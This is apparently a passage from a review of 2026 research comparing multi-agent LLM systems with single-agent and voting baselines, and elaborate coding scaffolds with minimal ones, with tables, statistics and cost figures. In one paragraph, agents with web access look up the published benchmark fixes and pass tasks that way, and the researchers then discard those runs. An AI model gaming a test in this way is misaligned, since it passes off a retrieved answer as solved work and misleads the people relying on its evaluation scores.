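A round of interaction raises accuracy only if p, the share of agents that are already right, is below a/(a + b), where a is the chance that a wrong agent corrects its mistake and b is the chance that a right agent makes a new one. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the threshold is two thirds. Agents that are right 50% of the time then improve to 55% after one round, while agents that are right 80% of the time fall to 76%, because they have far more correct answers to lose than mistakes to fix. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, who derives this threshold, assumes that a and b do not depend on how many other agents agree. Real models probably follow a majority more readily than a lone dissenter.

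Agreement is also less informative when agents follow the majority. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. After a debate, all five agreed on the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

### Two opposite results for mixture-of-agents

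The best evidence that cooperation helps on ordinary test questions comes from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They tested 34 configurations of four methods, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. A single answer scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times as much computation, the best voting configuration scored 68.7%, the best debate 70.0% and the best mixture-of-agents 71.4%.

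Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the opposite on the same benchmark. His mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below the voting frontier, an estimate of what a vote achieves at the same number of tokens. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Wunderlich and colleagues | Sajjadi Mohammadabadi |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the main test | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Questions | 1,000 | 250 |
| Unit of computation | Estimated running time | Tokens read and written |
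| Mixture-of-agents | Best of several sizes | One size, two layers |
| Unreadable answers | Program picks the likeliest option | Count as wrong |
| Mixture-of-agents minus voting | +2.7 points | −7.2 points |
| Debate minus voting | +1.3 points | −1.5 points |

The two results for debate are compatible, since the true difference could be zero in both experiments. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's 95% interval runs from −6.5 to +3.5 points, and each of Wunderlich and colleagues' scores is uncertain by about three points. For mixture-of-agents, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's interval runs from −11.8 to −2.8 points, which excludes a gain.

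The unit of computation looks like a possible explanation. Wunderlich and colleagues measured computation as estimated running time on eight graphics processors, and by their formulas writing a token takes about 12 times as long as reading one. This measure favours mixture-of-agents, in which most calls read several earlier answers. Their best version made 16 calls, using five proposers and four layers. If prompts and answers are equally long, it uses as many tokens as more than 40 independent samples, while the best vote used ten samples.

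But the choice of budget unit can't explain much of either result. Voting levelled off at around ten samples in Wunderlich and colleagues' test, so a vote over 40 would probably have scored about the same. A much smaller mixture-of-agents, with three proposers and one aggregator, scored 70.1%. Under the same assumption about lengths, it uses as many tokens as five or six samples, fewer than the ten-sample vote it beat. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, mixture-of-agents would have lost under any reasonable unit, because it scored about 51% while a vote over five answers scored about 56% with less than a third of the tokens.

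Model size doesn't fully explain the difference either. Wunderlich and colleagues repeated their test with Llama 3.1 8B, and two of the three sizes of mixture-of-agents that they recommend were still on the Pareto frontier. How each study handled unreadable answers may matter more. A mixture-of-agents takes its final answer from one call, so it gets the question wrong if that call runs out of tokens or doesn't follow the required format. A vote over 16 answers can still be right when a few of them are unreadable. Wunderlich and colleagues avoided the problem by taking the option to which the model gave the highest probability. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's description doesn't show how many of his system's errors were of this kind, so this explanation is a guess.

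Luck probably inflated the positive result. Wunderlich and colleagues chose the best configurations on the same questions they used to report the scores, and a method with two settings to vary has more chances of a lucky score than a vote with one. They argue that luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because similar configurations scored similarly and the pattern recurred on a second benchmark. These results suggest that a well-configured mixture-of-agents can beat voting by a point or two with some models, but a badly configured one can lose by more. The findings apply to older models without special training for long reasoning, and Wunderlich and colleagues leave open whether they hold for newer ones.

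### Tasks that require tools

The agents discussed so far only answered questions. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested systems that act in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). They combined nine OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five system designs on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. All designs had the same tools and task prompts.

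The designs were a single agent, independent workers, a planner with workers, a debate, and a hybrid in which the planner's workers can also talk to one another. The independent workers do not communicate, and a program simply joins their outputs without a vote. Averaged over the models, three of the designs solved these shares of the tasks:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent workers | Planner and workers |
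|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Workbench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in the game Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Debate was the best design on Workbench and BrowseComp-Plus, but it beat the single agent by only about three points. On PlanCraft, every multi-agent design scored at least 22 points below the single agent.

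The study's preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), gives examples that explain the extremes. To make a wall in PlanCraft, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. The planner assigned the lookup, an inventory check and the crafting to three agents, although all three could already see the inventory. In Finance Agent, one worker could study the news about a merger while another read the company's filings and a third assessed the effect on its operations. A single agent searched these sources one after another, and its search was narrower and shallower.

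The preprint reports that the systems had the same maximum number of steps and the same total of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per task. But it also reports that the planner and workers averaged 28 turns per task, against 7 for the single agent, and had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens. The limits were probably equal, but the multi-agent systems used more. That makes their losses on PlanCraft and SWE-bench Verified more convincing, and their gain on Finance Agent less so. Independent workers, which never communicate, account for about 20 of the 28 points gained there. A single agent run several times might have achieved much of this gain, but Kim and colleagues did not include such a baseline.

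Their main conclusion is that cooperation helps less as the single agent gets stronger, and stops helping once that agent alone solves about 45% of the tasks. The threshold comes from a regression that predicts performance from properties of the task and the system. In it, the number of agents has a coefficient of 0.040, and the product of the number of agents and the single agent's score has a coefficient of −0.236. Adding agents therefore raises predicted performance as long as the single agent's score is less than 0.040/0.236, or 0.17, standard deviations above the average, which is about 45%.

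The data are also compatible with a much lower or higher threshold, because the 95% interval for the coefficient of 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The 260 results also come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to be similar. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the product term that the threshold depends on was no longer statistically significant. They point out that the coefficient of the single agent's score remained significant, but it is positive, which shows only that several agents do well on the same tasks as one agent.

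The table shows the same problem. The single agent scored between 32% and 35% on Finance Agent, BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench. Adding a planner and workers raised the score by 28 points on Finance Agent, made no difference on BrowseComp-Plus and lowered it by 7 points on Terminal-Bench. How well a task divides into independent parts seems to matter at least as much as the single agent's score. The threshold correctly predicted whether cooperation would help in 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, although each combination was tested on only 20 tasks per design. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule and do not claim that it holds universally, which seems right. The leading models of late 2026 solve far more of these tasks than the models they tested, so if the rule holds, extra agents are now unlikely to help on most of these benchmarks.

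### One agent that plays every part

A multi-agent system may also do better because its developer has broken the task into sensible steps, which a single agent can follow too. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) uses a single agent following the same steps as a baseline for workflows in which every agent runs on the same model.

The method runs the whole workflow in a single conversation. When the workflow calls for a new agent, such as a reviewer, the program appends that agent's instructions to the conversation and calls the model again. It runs any tools the agent requests, adds the results, and uses the workflow's rules to choose the next role. The model therefore acts as programmer, reviewer and editor in turn, and what it wrote in earlier roles stays in the conversation.

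The paper proves that this produces the same text as separate agents if the tools always return the same result for the same input, the choice of the next agent depends only on the visible conversation, and the model's random draws are the same. The proof also assumes that the separate agents see the same history as the single one. In practice, separate agents often see only part of the conversation, so the single agent works with more context. This could help or distract it, and the experiments are needed to find out which.

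The main experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with two programs that design workflows automatically, AFlow and the paper's own OneFlow:

| Benchmark | AFlow, separate agents | AFlow, one agent | OneFlow, separate agents | OneFlow, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
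| HotpotQA | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (questions about a text) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

With OneFlow's workflows, the single agent matched or slightly outperformed separate agents on every benchmark. With AFlow's workflows, it did worse on four of the six benchmarks, including HotpotQA, where it trailed by 3.7 points. The paper's description of the single agent as matching the original workflows is therefore somewhat generous for AFlow, though fair for OneFlow. OneFlow was designed to produce workflows with few agents and long instructions, and these may be easier for one agent to follow.

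The single agent also cost less in total over the six benchmarks, by 35% with AFlow's workflows and 20% with OneFlow's. These estimates assume an ideal cache, where each part of the conversation is charged for only once. Providers still charge a reduced price for cached text, so the actual savings would be smaller. When the researchers ran Qwen3-8B on their own hardware with a working cache, the single agent took about as long as the separate agents (53.5 seconds versus 55.0 with AFlow, and 4.8 versus 4.3 with OneFlow).

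This baseline separates the effect of dividing up the task from the effect of using separate agents, which the term "multi-agent" usually combines. If one agent achieves the same score with the same instructions in the same order, the gain comes from how the developer divided up the task, and separate agents are unnecessary. If it scores lower, as on HotpotQA, giving each step a fresh context may help.

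### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected the results of nine studies, including those by Choi, Tran, Kim, Wunderlich and their colleagues, to see how much the findings depend on the baseline. Five of the studies compared multi-agent systems both with a single answer and with a vote or similar use of repeated samples, which gave 318 pairs of comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 pairs, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the baseline used repeated samples.

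Most of the 53 wins that disappeared against the better baseline were weak to begin with. Only 15 of them had a lead over a single answer that was larger than chance could easily explain.

Not all of the 70 remaining wins show a benefit from cooperation, because many of the multi-agent systems used more computation than the baseline. The audit also compared each of the 358 multi-agent configurations in these five studies with its baseline, taking into account which had the larger budget. In 244 cases, a baseline that used no more resources did at least as well. In seven, the multi-agent system beat a baseline that used at least as many resources. The other 107 cases remain undecided.

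In the eight studies with a sampled or budget-matched baseline, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points below the baseline on average, and they averaged below it in every study. In the ninth study, by Wunderlich and colleagues, they averaged 2.0 points above the baseline. Some of these averages depend on what counts as a multi-agent system. For example, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi regards Tran and Kiela's sequential workers as a single line of reasoning in stages. Excluding those workers changes the average difference in Tran and Kiela's study from −0.7 points to +0.2.

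He warns that the nine studies are not a random sample. Six of them set out to check claims about multi-agent systems sceptically, and one contributes 180 of the 516 configurations in the audit. The 4.2 points therefore can't be used as an estimate for multi-agent systems in general. A sample of papers that introduce new systems would probably favour cooperation much more, but it would also be biased. For example, one method was 8.9 points ahead of its baselines in the paper that introduced it and 2.4 points behind in a later audit.

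### When cooperation can help

The information argument assumes that all the evidence is available to one agent. If each agent has facts that the others lack, their messages can contain new information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle in which five agents choose among four candidates. All of them see four criteria that favour the wrong candidate, and each also sees two of six further criteria that favour the right one. The results were:

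| Method | Correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over 30 answers, each based on one agent's evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Debate with messages from unrelated puzzles | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Random choice | 25.0% | 0 |
| One call with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |

Debate clearly beat voting, which reinforces the mistake that most agents make. But it did worse than guessing, and worse than a debate in which the messages were irrelevant, so the agents were hardly using what they told one another. All five agents mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of the puzzles. A single call given all the information solved nearly all the puzzles at a thirtieth of the cost. Splitting the evidence therefore makes sense only when it can't all fit in one prompt, or when gathering it takes so much work that several agents have to divide the work, as in Finance Agent.

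An outside verifier can also make debate help more agents. In the model of revision above, debate harms strong agents because they sometimes abandon correct answers. If a test suite blocks most of those changes and b falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the threshold rises from 67% to 95%, and debate helps all but the very best agents. But a fair baseline needs the same verifier, and may gain just as much by using it to choose among independent samples.

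Models that make different mistakes should be better at correcting one another than copies of one model. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities from the first round, against 42.9% for teams of identical models. There is little evidence that this raises the final score. Kim and colleagues found that teams of stronger and weaker models with a planner scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the strong model. Mixed debates gained 2.0 points, mostly because of the stronger member. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, an automatically designed mix of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku beat the best single-model workflow by at most 0.4 points on two of six benchmarks, tied on one and lost on three. The baseline for a mixed team should therefore be its strongest member working alone with the team's whole budget.

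The last condition is a context that one agent can't use well. Tran and Kiela damaged the text given to Qwen3-30B in four ways and compared a single call with sequential workers, both with a cap of 1,000 thinking tokens. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with blanks or random words, the single call was still ahead. At 70% the workers were better, probably because working in steps helped them separate the remaining facts from the noise. Deleting tokens gave the workers no lasting advantage. Adding on-topic but irrelevant sentences, which is the closest of the four to a real search result, narrowed the single call's lead but didn't reverse it.

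## Does an elaborate scaffold beat a minimal one around the same model?

A scaffold can be elaborate without using several agents. Compared with a minimal agent, Anthropic's Claude Code adds long instructions, separate tools for reading and editing files, and a program that shortens the conversation when it grows too long.

Some comparisons that keep the model fixed find very large differences between scaffolds. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites two. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 23.8 points among six scaffolds in *Harness-Bench* (2026), and 27.4 points among five scaffolds around one model in Claw-SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents. Liu and Han point out that nearly all such figures come from a single run of each model in each scaffold, so part of the gap may be luck. Part may also depend on how well the researchers connected each scaffold to the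 benchmark, since one scaffold in Claw-SWE-bench scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

### Identical runs give different scores

Scores vary even when the same model runs in the same scaffold on the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each, at two temperatures, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The highest and lowest scores among ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

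If the standard deviation of one run is 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. Two runs of the same scaffold would then differ by more than 3 points about one time in six. Comparing more scaffolds widens the expected gap between best and worst, to 3.8 points for six equally good scaffolds with one run each. Noise of this size can't explain a spread of 23.8 or 27.4 points, but it could explain many smaller claimed leads, such as the 2.4 points Zhipu AI advertises for its own scaffold over Claude Code with the same model.

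Averaging several runs reduces the noise, but only by a factor of the square root of the number of runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested three agents with two models each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Each of the six agent-model pairings ran 52 times. The standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 in the median pairing, while the average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. In comparisons with three runs per pairing, the weaker pairing scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

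### Flips, paired tests and power

Two scaffolds that attempt the same tasks can be compared task by task, which removes the luck of drawing easy or hard tasks. A flip is a task that passes in one run and fails in the other. If scaffold A alone passes b tasks and scaffold B alone passes c, out of n tasks in total, then

flip rate = (b + c)/n, and difference in pass rate = (b − c)/n

Only the tasks that one scaffold passes and the other fails help to decide which scaffold is better. If the scaffolds are equally good, each of these tasks is like a coin toss, and McNemar's exact test calculates how often fair coins would split at least as unevenly. In one of Liu and Han's comparisons, Claude Code passed 11 tasks that a minimal agent failed and failed 3 that it passed, a lead of 2.0 percentage points over 391 tasks. Fourteen fair coins would split at least this unevenly 5.7% of the time, so the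 lead just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. Correcting for the three comparisons made puts it further from the threshold.

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. With 45 tasks and a flip rate of 14%, we expect about six flips. Five flips in the same direction are not significant at the 5% level, because that would happen by chance 6.25% of the time, but six are, at 3.1%. Even if every flip favoured the same scaffold, the test would detect the difference only 62% of the time, because that is how often there would be six or more flips. Liu and Han calculate that a test on 45 tasks detects a difference of 12.9 points about half the time, while a test on 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time.

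To show that two scaffolds are about equally good, a researcher chooses a margin, such as 5 points, and checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. Failing to find a difference isn't enough. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, Claude Code scored 1.8 points below the minimal agent, with an interval from −4.7 to +1.1. This rules out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction, but Claude Code could still be 3 points worse. Liu and Han tightened the margin from 10 points to 5 after running the larger set of tasks. Changing a margin afterwards is usually suspect, but this change made equivalence harder to show.

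### Seven models in three scaffolds

Liu and Han compared Claude Code and OpenCode, two elaborate coding agents, with mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool and never shortens the conversation. They used 492 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Seven models attempted the 45 tasks that annotators estimated would take an engineer at least an hour, and four of those models also attempted the other 447.

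An earlier round of runs was discarded because agents with web access had looked up the published fixes. DeepSeek and Qwen models did so in 312 of 439 attempts. Of the scored attempts that had fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts. If these runs had counted, a scaffold could have gained points just by making web searches easier. The reported runs therefore had no internet access except to the model itself.

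On the 45 hard tasks, the numbers passed were as follows, with any reruns listed after the first run:

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11 and 10 | 15 and 13 | 11 and 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 (of 43) and 20 | 17 and 18 | 17 and 14 (of 44) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 and 23 | 22 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22 and 19 | 20 and 18 | 18 and 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 23 and 24 | 26 and 24 | 21 and 24 |
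| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24 and 23 | 21 and 20 | 27 and 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37 and 36 | 37 | 38 |

Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode each had the highest pass rate with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for the highest with the seventh, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven, Claude Code was 0.4 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent and 1.5 ahead of OpenCode, but the true difference could easily be zero in both cases. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run and the same number in the second.

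The 447-task set gives tighter bounds: averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is the clearest evidence that an elaborate scaffold adds little to a command line on this benchmark, though it comes from only four models. A single run can mislead even with 445 scored tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of one another in the first run, but in the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

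Changing the scaffold flipped the outcome of a median of 13% of the hard tasks, the same as a rerun, while changing the model flipped 26%. Scaffolds can still affect the overall score when these flip rates are equal, because flips can either cancel out or all go one way. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 9.2 points below mini-SWE-agent, even though changing the scaffold with a Qwen model flipped at most 16% of those tasks, compared with 13% for a rerun.

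A better check is whether a scaffold beats another on the same tasks in a second run. For the two Qwen models, Liu and Han looked at hard tasks that only one of a pair of scaffolds solved in each run. The same scaffold solved the task both times in 5 cases, and a different one solved it each time in 7. When they compared the two models in the same scaffold, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases. These numbers are small, but they give no sign that any scaffold reliably solves tasks that other scaffolds don't.

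Liu and Han also removed parts of Claude Code while keeping Claude Opus 5 as the model. The unmodified version passed 35 or 36 of the hard tasks. A version without file-editing tools, one without a shell, and one that was a year older each passed between 34 and 37. They also detected no difference between the three scaffolds on two benchmarks outside software repair, which they ran with one model.

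### The same scaffold can lose with one model and win with another

OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B is too large to be luck. On the larger set, it trailed Claude Code by 7.9 points and mini-SWE-agent by 9.2. Part of the deficit is probably because OpenCode cuts off a response at 32,000 tokens and doesn't ask the model to continue. This ended 34 attempts, and 33 of them failed, mostly before the model had edited any file. Claude Code cut off responses in 52 attempts, but it told the model to continue and lost only one attempt this way.

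Leaving out tasks on which either scaffold hit a limit or crashed cuts OpenCode's deficits about in half, to 3.4 and 4.6 points. On 73 affected tasks, successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 when the response limit was raised to 131,000 tokens. The change is in the expected direction, but a split at least this uneven would occur 7.6% of the time if the higher limit had no effect.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode did best, passing 27 of the hard tasks in both runs. mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20, which put OpenCode 14 points ahead. This is the largest of the 21 differences between scaffolds on the hard tasks, and the largest of many noisy differences is usually an overestimate. On the 447 other tasks, OpenCode led by only 1.8 points.

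### The larger effect on cost

Liu and Han found bigger differences in cost than in accuracy, at least for some models. This table gives the average cost per attempt, with the first run before the rerun where there were two:

| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 45 tasks (yuan) | 1.81 and 2.09 | 0.97 and 1.06 | 0.56 and 0.52 | 3.2 and 4.0 |
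| HY4-Preview, 45 tasks (yuan) | 2.86 and 2.42 | 4.13 and 3.20 | 2.41 and 1.63 | 1.7 and 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 45 tasks (yuan) | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 447 tasks (yuan) | 0.143 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 45 tasks (dollars) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.08 |

These costs depend on the length of the scaffold's instructions and tool descriptions, how much of the conversation it keeps, and the number of steps. The instructions and tool descriptions take about 16,600 tokens per step in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent took about the same number of steps, so Claude Code's longer prompts made it more expensive. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite having the shortest instructions, because it took 141 steps while Claude Code took 104.

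An equal token budget can also change how scaffolds compare. Liu and Han rescored one run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, counting any attempt in which the model wrote more than about 7,900 tokens as a failure. Without this limit, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. With it, Claude Code scored 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%, because the model writes most in mini-SWE-agent. An agent that knew about the limit might have written less, and a limit on input tokens could have produced a different ranking.

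Cost also varied more than accuracy in other studies. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that each success in Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much as in Pi, a scaffold with only a few basic tools, at comparable success rates. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, describes HarnessTax, a study in which researchers from UC Berkeley and the evaluation company Arena ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi, with three attempts at 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. The choice of scaffold changed pass rates by a few points but multiplied the cost.

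The most extreme token ratio comes from Vats and Golev (2026). *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* ran two models once each in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose (1.15 million against 28,000 with Qwen 3.6 Plus).

The 40-fold ratio is probably too high. Goose's reported usage is roughly 13,000 tokens per attempt over 18 turns, or about 750 per turn. That is less than mini-SWE-agent's instructions and tool description alone, and Goose is a much larger program that loads a list of the project's files in advance. Its token count therefore probably leaves out text that it sent repeatedly. Vats and Golev took Goose's total from a different field than the others' and mention accounting as a possible cause of the gap. The accuracy results are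 also uncertain. The solved-task counts in two of the paper's tables differ by up to two, or 4 percentage points on a set of 50.

### Hundreds of tasks and thousands of attempts

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro with 642 tasks. They measured these pass rates:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
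|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold made almost no difference for GLM-5.3, but Inkling scored 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode. Inkling also scored lower in Pi than with a bare command line, even though Pi provides file tools.

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved nearly everything, so their scores had little room to differ between scaffolds. Inkling failed 1.9 times as often in Pi as in OpenCode, and Kimi K3 failed 1.7 times as often. Kimi K3's ratio is much less certain because it rests on 23 flips, but it shows how high scores can hide a scaffold's effect. Each task had only one counted attempt per pairing, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results would change in a rerun.

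Dan and colleagues attribute 0.3% of the variance in outcomes to the scaffold and 2.7% to the model. These shares are small because most of the variance comes from the difficulty of individual tasks and from luck. The models' average pass rates still differ by more than eight points, so a factor that explains little of the variance can matter to a user.

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, ran the largest of these tests. It has 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, and covers 12 models, five scaffolds and three levels of reasoning effort. With three attempts at each setting and one combination of model and scaffold left out, this came to 53,100 attempts. Some of the results were:

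| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7% | 56.0% | 44.6% | 49.4% | 38.1% |
| Average of 11 models | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 42.9% |

Koc and colleagues conclude from the bottom row that the choice of scaffold had little effect. That holds for the average, but someone using GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol would lose about ten points by choosing Claude Code over Pi or Hermes. Each figure for a single model comes from 900 attempts, and repeated attempts at the whole set typically varied by about 2 points, so rerun noise doesn't explain gaps of ten points. The choice of scaffold can also change which model scores higher. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2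 by 4.3 points in Pi but trailed it by 7.6 in Claude Code.

Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, which came first, but its 0.01-point lead over Pi is meaningless. The grading rules affect the ranking more. Many tasks require the agent to name the files it relied on, and an otherwise correct answer fails without those names. In the restaurant task, GPT-6.1 Sol failed for this reason alone in eight of nine attempts with Codex and one of nine with OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues left out the requirements to name sources and handle outdated information, Codex moved from fourth place to first.

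### A gap of 28 points on GAIA

GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered predictions and then tested five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts per question. The ReAct scaffold is a simple agent loop. Planner-Actor-Rater adds separate roles for planning the work and reviewing progress. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan before it uses any tools.

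On the harder of the two levels tested, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. This 28-point gap excludes runs that stopped because of a software fault in handling Anthropic's web results, which mostly affected the two planning scaffolds. If those runs count as failures, the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffolds is 14 points. Counting them as failures understates the planning scaffolds' performance, but excluding them may overstate it if the fault was more common on difficult questions that needed more web pages.

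The tools also differed. ReAct had a web browser, while the planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the gap can't be attributed to planning alone. Comparing the two planning scaffolds avoids both this problem and the software fault, because they used the same tools and the fault was absent. On the harder level, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with Planner-Actor-Rater. This suggests that a scaffold's structure can matter by itself, though with only 86 questions the size of the effect is uncertain.

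Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money, contrary to the registered plan. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may have supplied some of the missing reasoning. Similarly, Liu and Han found that switching off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but raised its scores in Claude Code and OpenCode by 2 to 3 points. Some of the benefit on GAIA might therefore disappear with models that reason before they act.

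### Do weaker models gain more?

Starace predicted that stronger models would show smaller gaps between scaffolds, but the prediction failed. It seemed plausible because a strong model may plan its work and test its changes without being told to, while a weak one has to rely on the scaffold. On GAIA's easier level, the gaps for Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were 25, 13 and 3 points, as predicted. On the harder level they were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model had the largest gap. These figures exclude the runs with the software fault.

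A large gap also doesn't necessarily mean that a better scaffold helped the model. Haiku's gap on the easier level arose because planner-then-executor scored only 22.6%, much worse than the other two scaffolds, including the simple loop. A weak model may struggle to follow a procedure that a strong one can use.

Newer data fit the prediction somewhat better. The finance company Ramp ran models both in their developers' own scaffolds and with a command line alone. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, compared the changes for 13 models with their scores on a general intelligence index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. These are the three largest losses and the three smallest, one of which was a gain:

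| Model | Index | Own scaffold | Command line alone | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |

Stronger models tended to lose less, but the index explains only 30% of the variation in losses, and chance would produce a trend this strong about 5% of the time. Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have almost the same index score but very different losses. The pattern may partly reflect differences between companies, since the two OpenAI models in the table lost nearly ten points each and the two Claude models lost almost nothing.

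In ShellBench, the choice of scaffold mattered more for the strongest models. The median spread between scaffolds was 9.9 points for the top five models and 6.2 for all eleven that ran in every scaffold. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, by contrast, the weakest of three models was the most sensitive to the scaffold, but the other two were near the maximum score. *DAR* (2026), which tests reasoning about rules and obligations, reports that Claude Code helped several Qwen models with numerical questions but did not consistently beat direct prompting for weaker models.

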